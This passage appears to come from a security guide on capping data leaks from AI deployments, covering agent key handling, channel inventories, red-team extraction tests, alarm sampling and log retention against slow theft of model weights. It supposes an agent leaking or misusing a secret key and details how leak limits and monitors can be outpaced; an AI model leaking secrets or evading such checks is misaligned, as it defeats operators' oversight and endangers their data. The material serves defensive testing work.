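The remedy is to keep the key from the agent. If the agent needs an encrypted file, trusted software can hold the key, decrypt the file and pass on only the contents. This software also has to restrict which files the agent may request, since the agent could misuse the key through the software without ever reading it. The owner should replace the key when making the change, in case the agent has already leaked part of it or saved a copy.

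The form and the cap are still useful for larger secrets. At 680 bits a day, the agent would need about 35 days to leak a 24,000-bit page of the confidential code. The operator should repeat the six steps for the most sensitive information the agent can still read.

### Acceptance tests

Before the operator relies on a limit, it should test it and decide in advance what counts as a pass.

Setting the limit can start with a signed inventory of channels. For each channel, the inventory gives the most bits it can carry in a day, the evidence for that number and the person responsible. The total across all channels has to fit within the leak budget. If the budget depends on replay checks, the inventory should also list the conditions those checks need. Rinberg and colleagues add that the checking machine must not become another route for leaks, and suggest letting it send out only its decisions.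 They also suggest storing cryptographic fingerprints of the logs on several independent systems, so that an attacker can't alter a log without leaving a mismatch.

Next, an authorised team with the same access as the adversary in the example tries to extract random dummy data. On the 100 GB link, it should extract no more than 4.2 GB in an hour, plus the 0.4 GB in the bucket. If it extracts more, the inventory is wrong. If it extracts less, the operator should keep the calculated figure, because a real attacker may be more skilful or have more time. For the bug-report agent, the operator puts a dummy key in the protected store and confirms that the team can't recover it from the agent's files, memory or reports.

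A burst test checks whether the limit holds during traffic spikes and whether the delays are acceptable to customers. *DualScale* (2026) found that traffic on Azure varied from second to second, minute to minute and hour to hour, so the test should include variation on all three timescales. The operator can replay a recorded busy day, add short spikes, and restart the meter during one of them. The limit passes if total output never exceeds the bucket size plus the refill and interactive users wait no longer than the operator has promised.

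The alarms need a separate test. Suppose the team alters 1% of the cluster's answers, and the alarm needs 100 altered answers as evidence. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that the operator must sample 12,460 answers to be 99% sure of including at least 100 altered ones. If answers average 500 tokens, the cluster writes a billion answers a day, so checking 1 in 10,000 would supply the sample in about three hours.

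Someone then has to read the alarm and act on it. The team should measure the time from the first altered answer to the moment the data stops leaving, and run at least one test at night or on a weekend. The operator can use the measured time in the decision rule, but only for the kind of theft it tested. Rinberg and colleagues suggest responding in stages, by slowing the accounts involved, isolating the suspect machines, and asking users whether they have a legitimate explanation. In the example, the operator may have to isolate a machine before knowing the cause, because an attacker can extract the compressed weights in 15 hours if the checks fail.

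The cluster's operator should also keep the meter's records and the replay results for investigators for at least 530 days, the time a slow theft of the full weights would take. Kutscher warns that the usual 90 days of logs can leave an organisation unable to tell how a long intrusion began.

Finally, the operator should set a date to review the limit, perhaps every three months. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.1 billion requests to one platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Daily requests rose until late summer and autumn, then fell. Over the year, inputs became longer and outputs shorter. A cap that fitted the autumn peak would have left much more unused room by spring, so a fall in traffic is as good a reason to review the limit as a rise.

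The operator should also review the limit early when changing the model, opening another site or adding a tool to an agent, and when new research on compression comes out. If thieves learnt to shrink the example's weights 32-fold instead of 16-fold, the 33-day theft would take 17 days without any change to the cluster.
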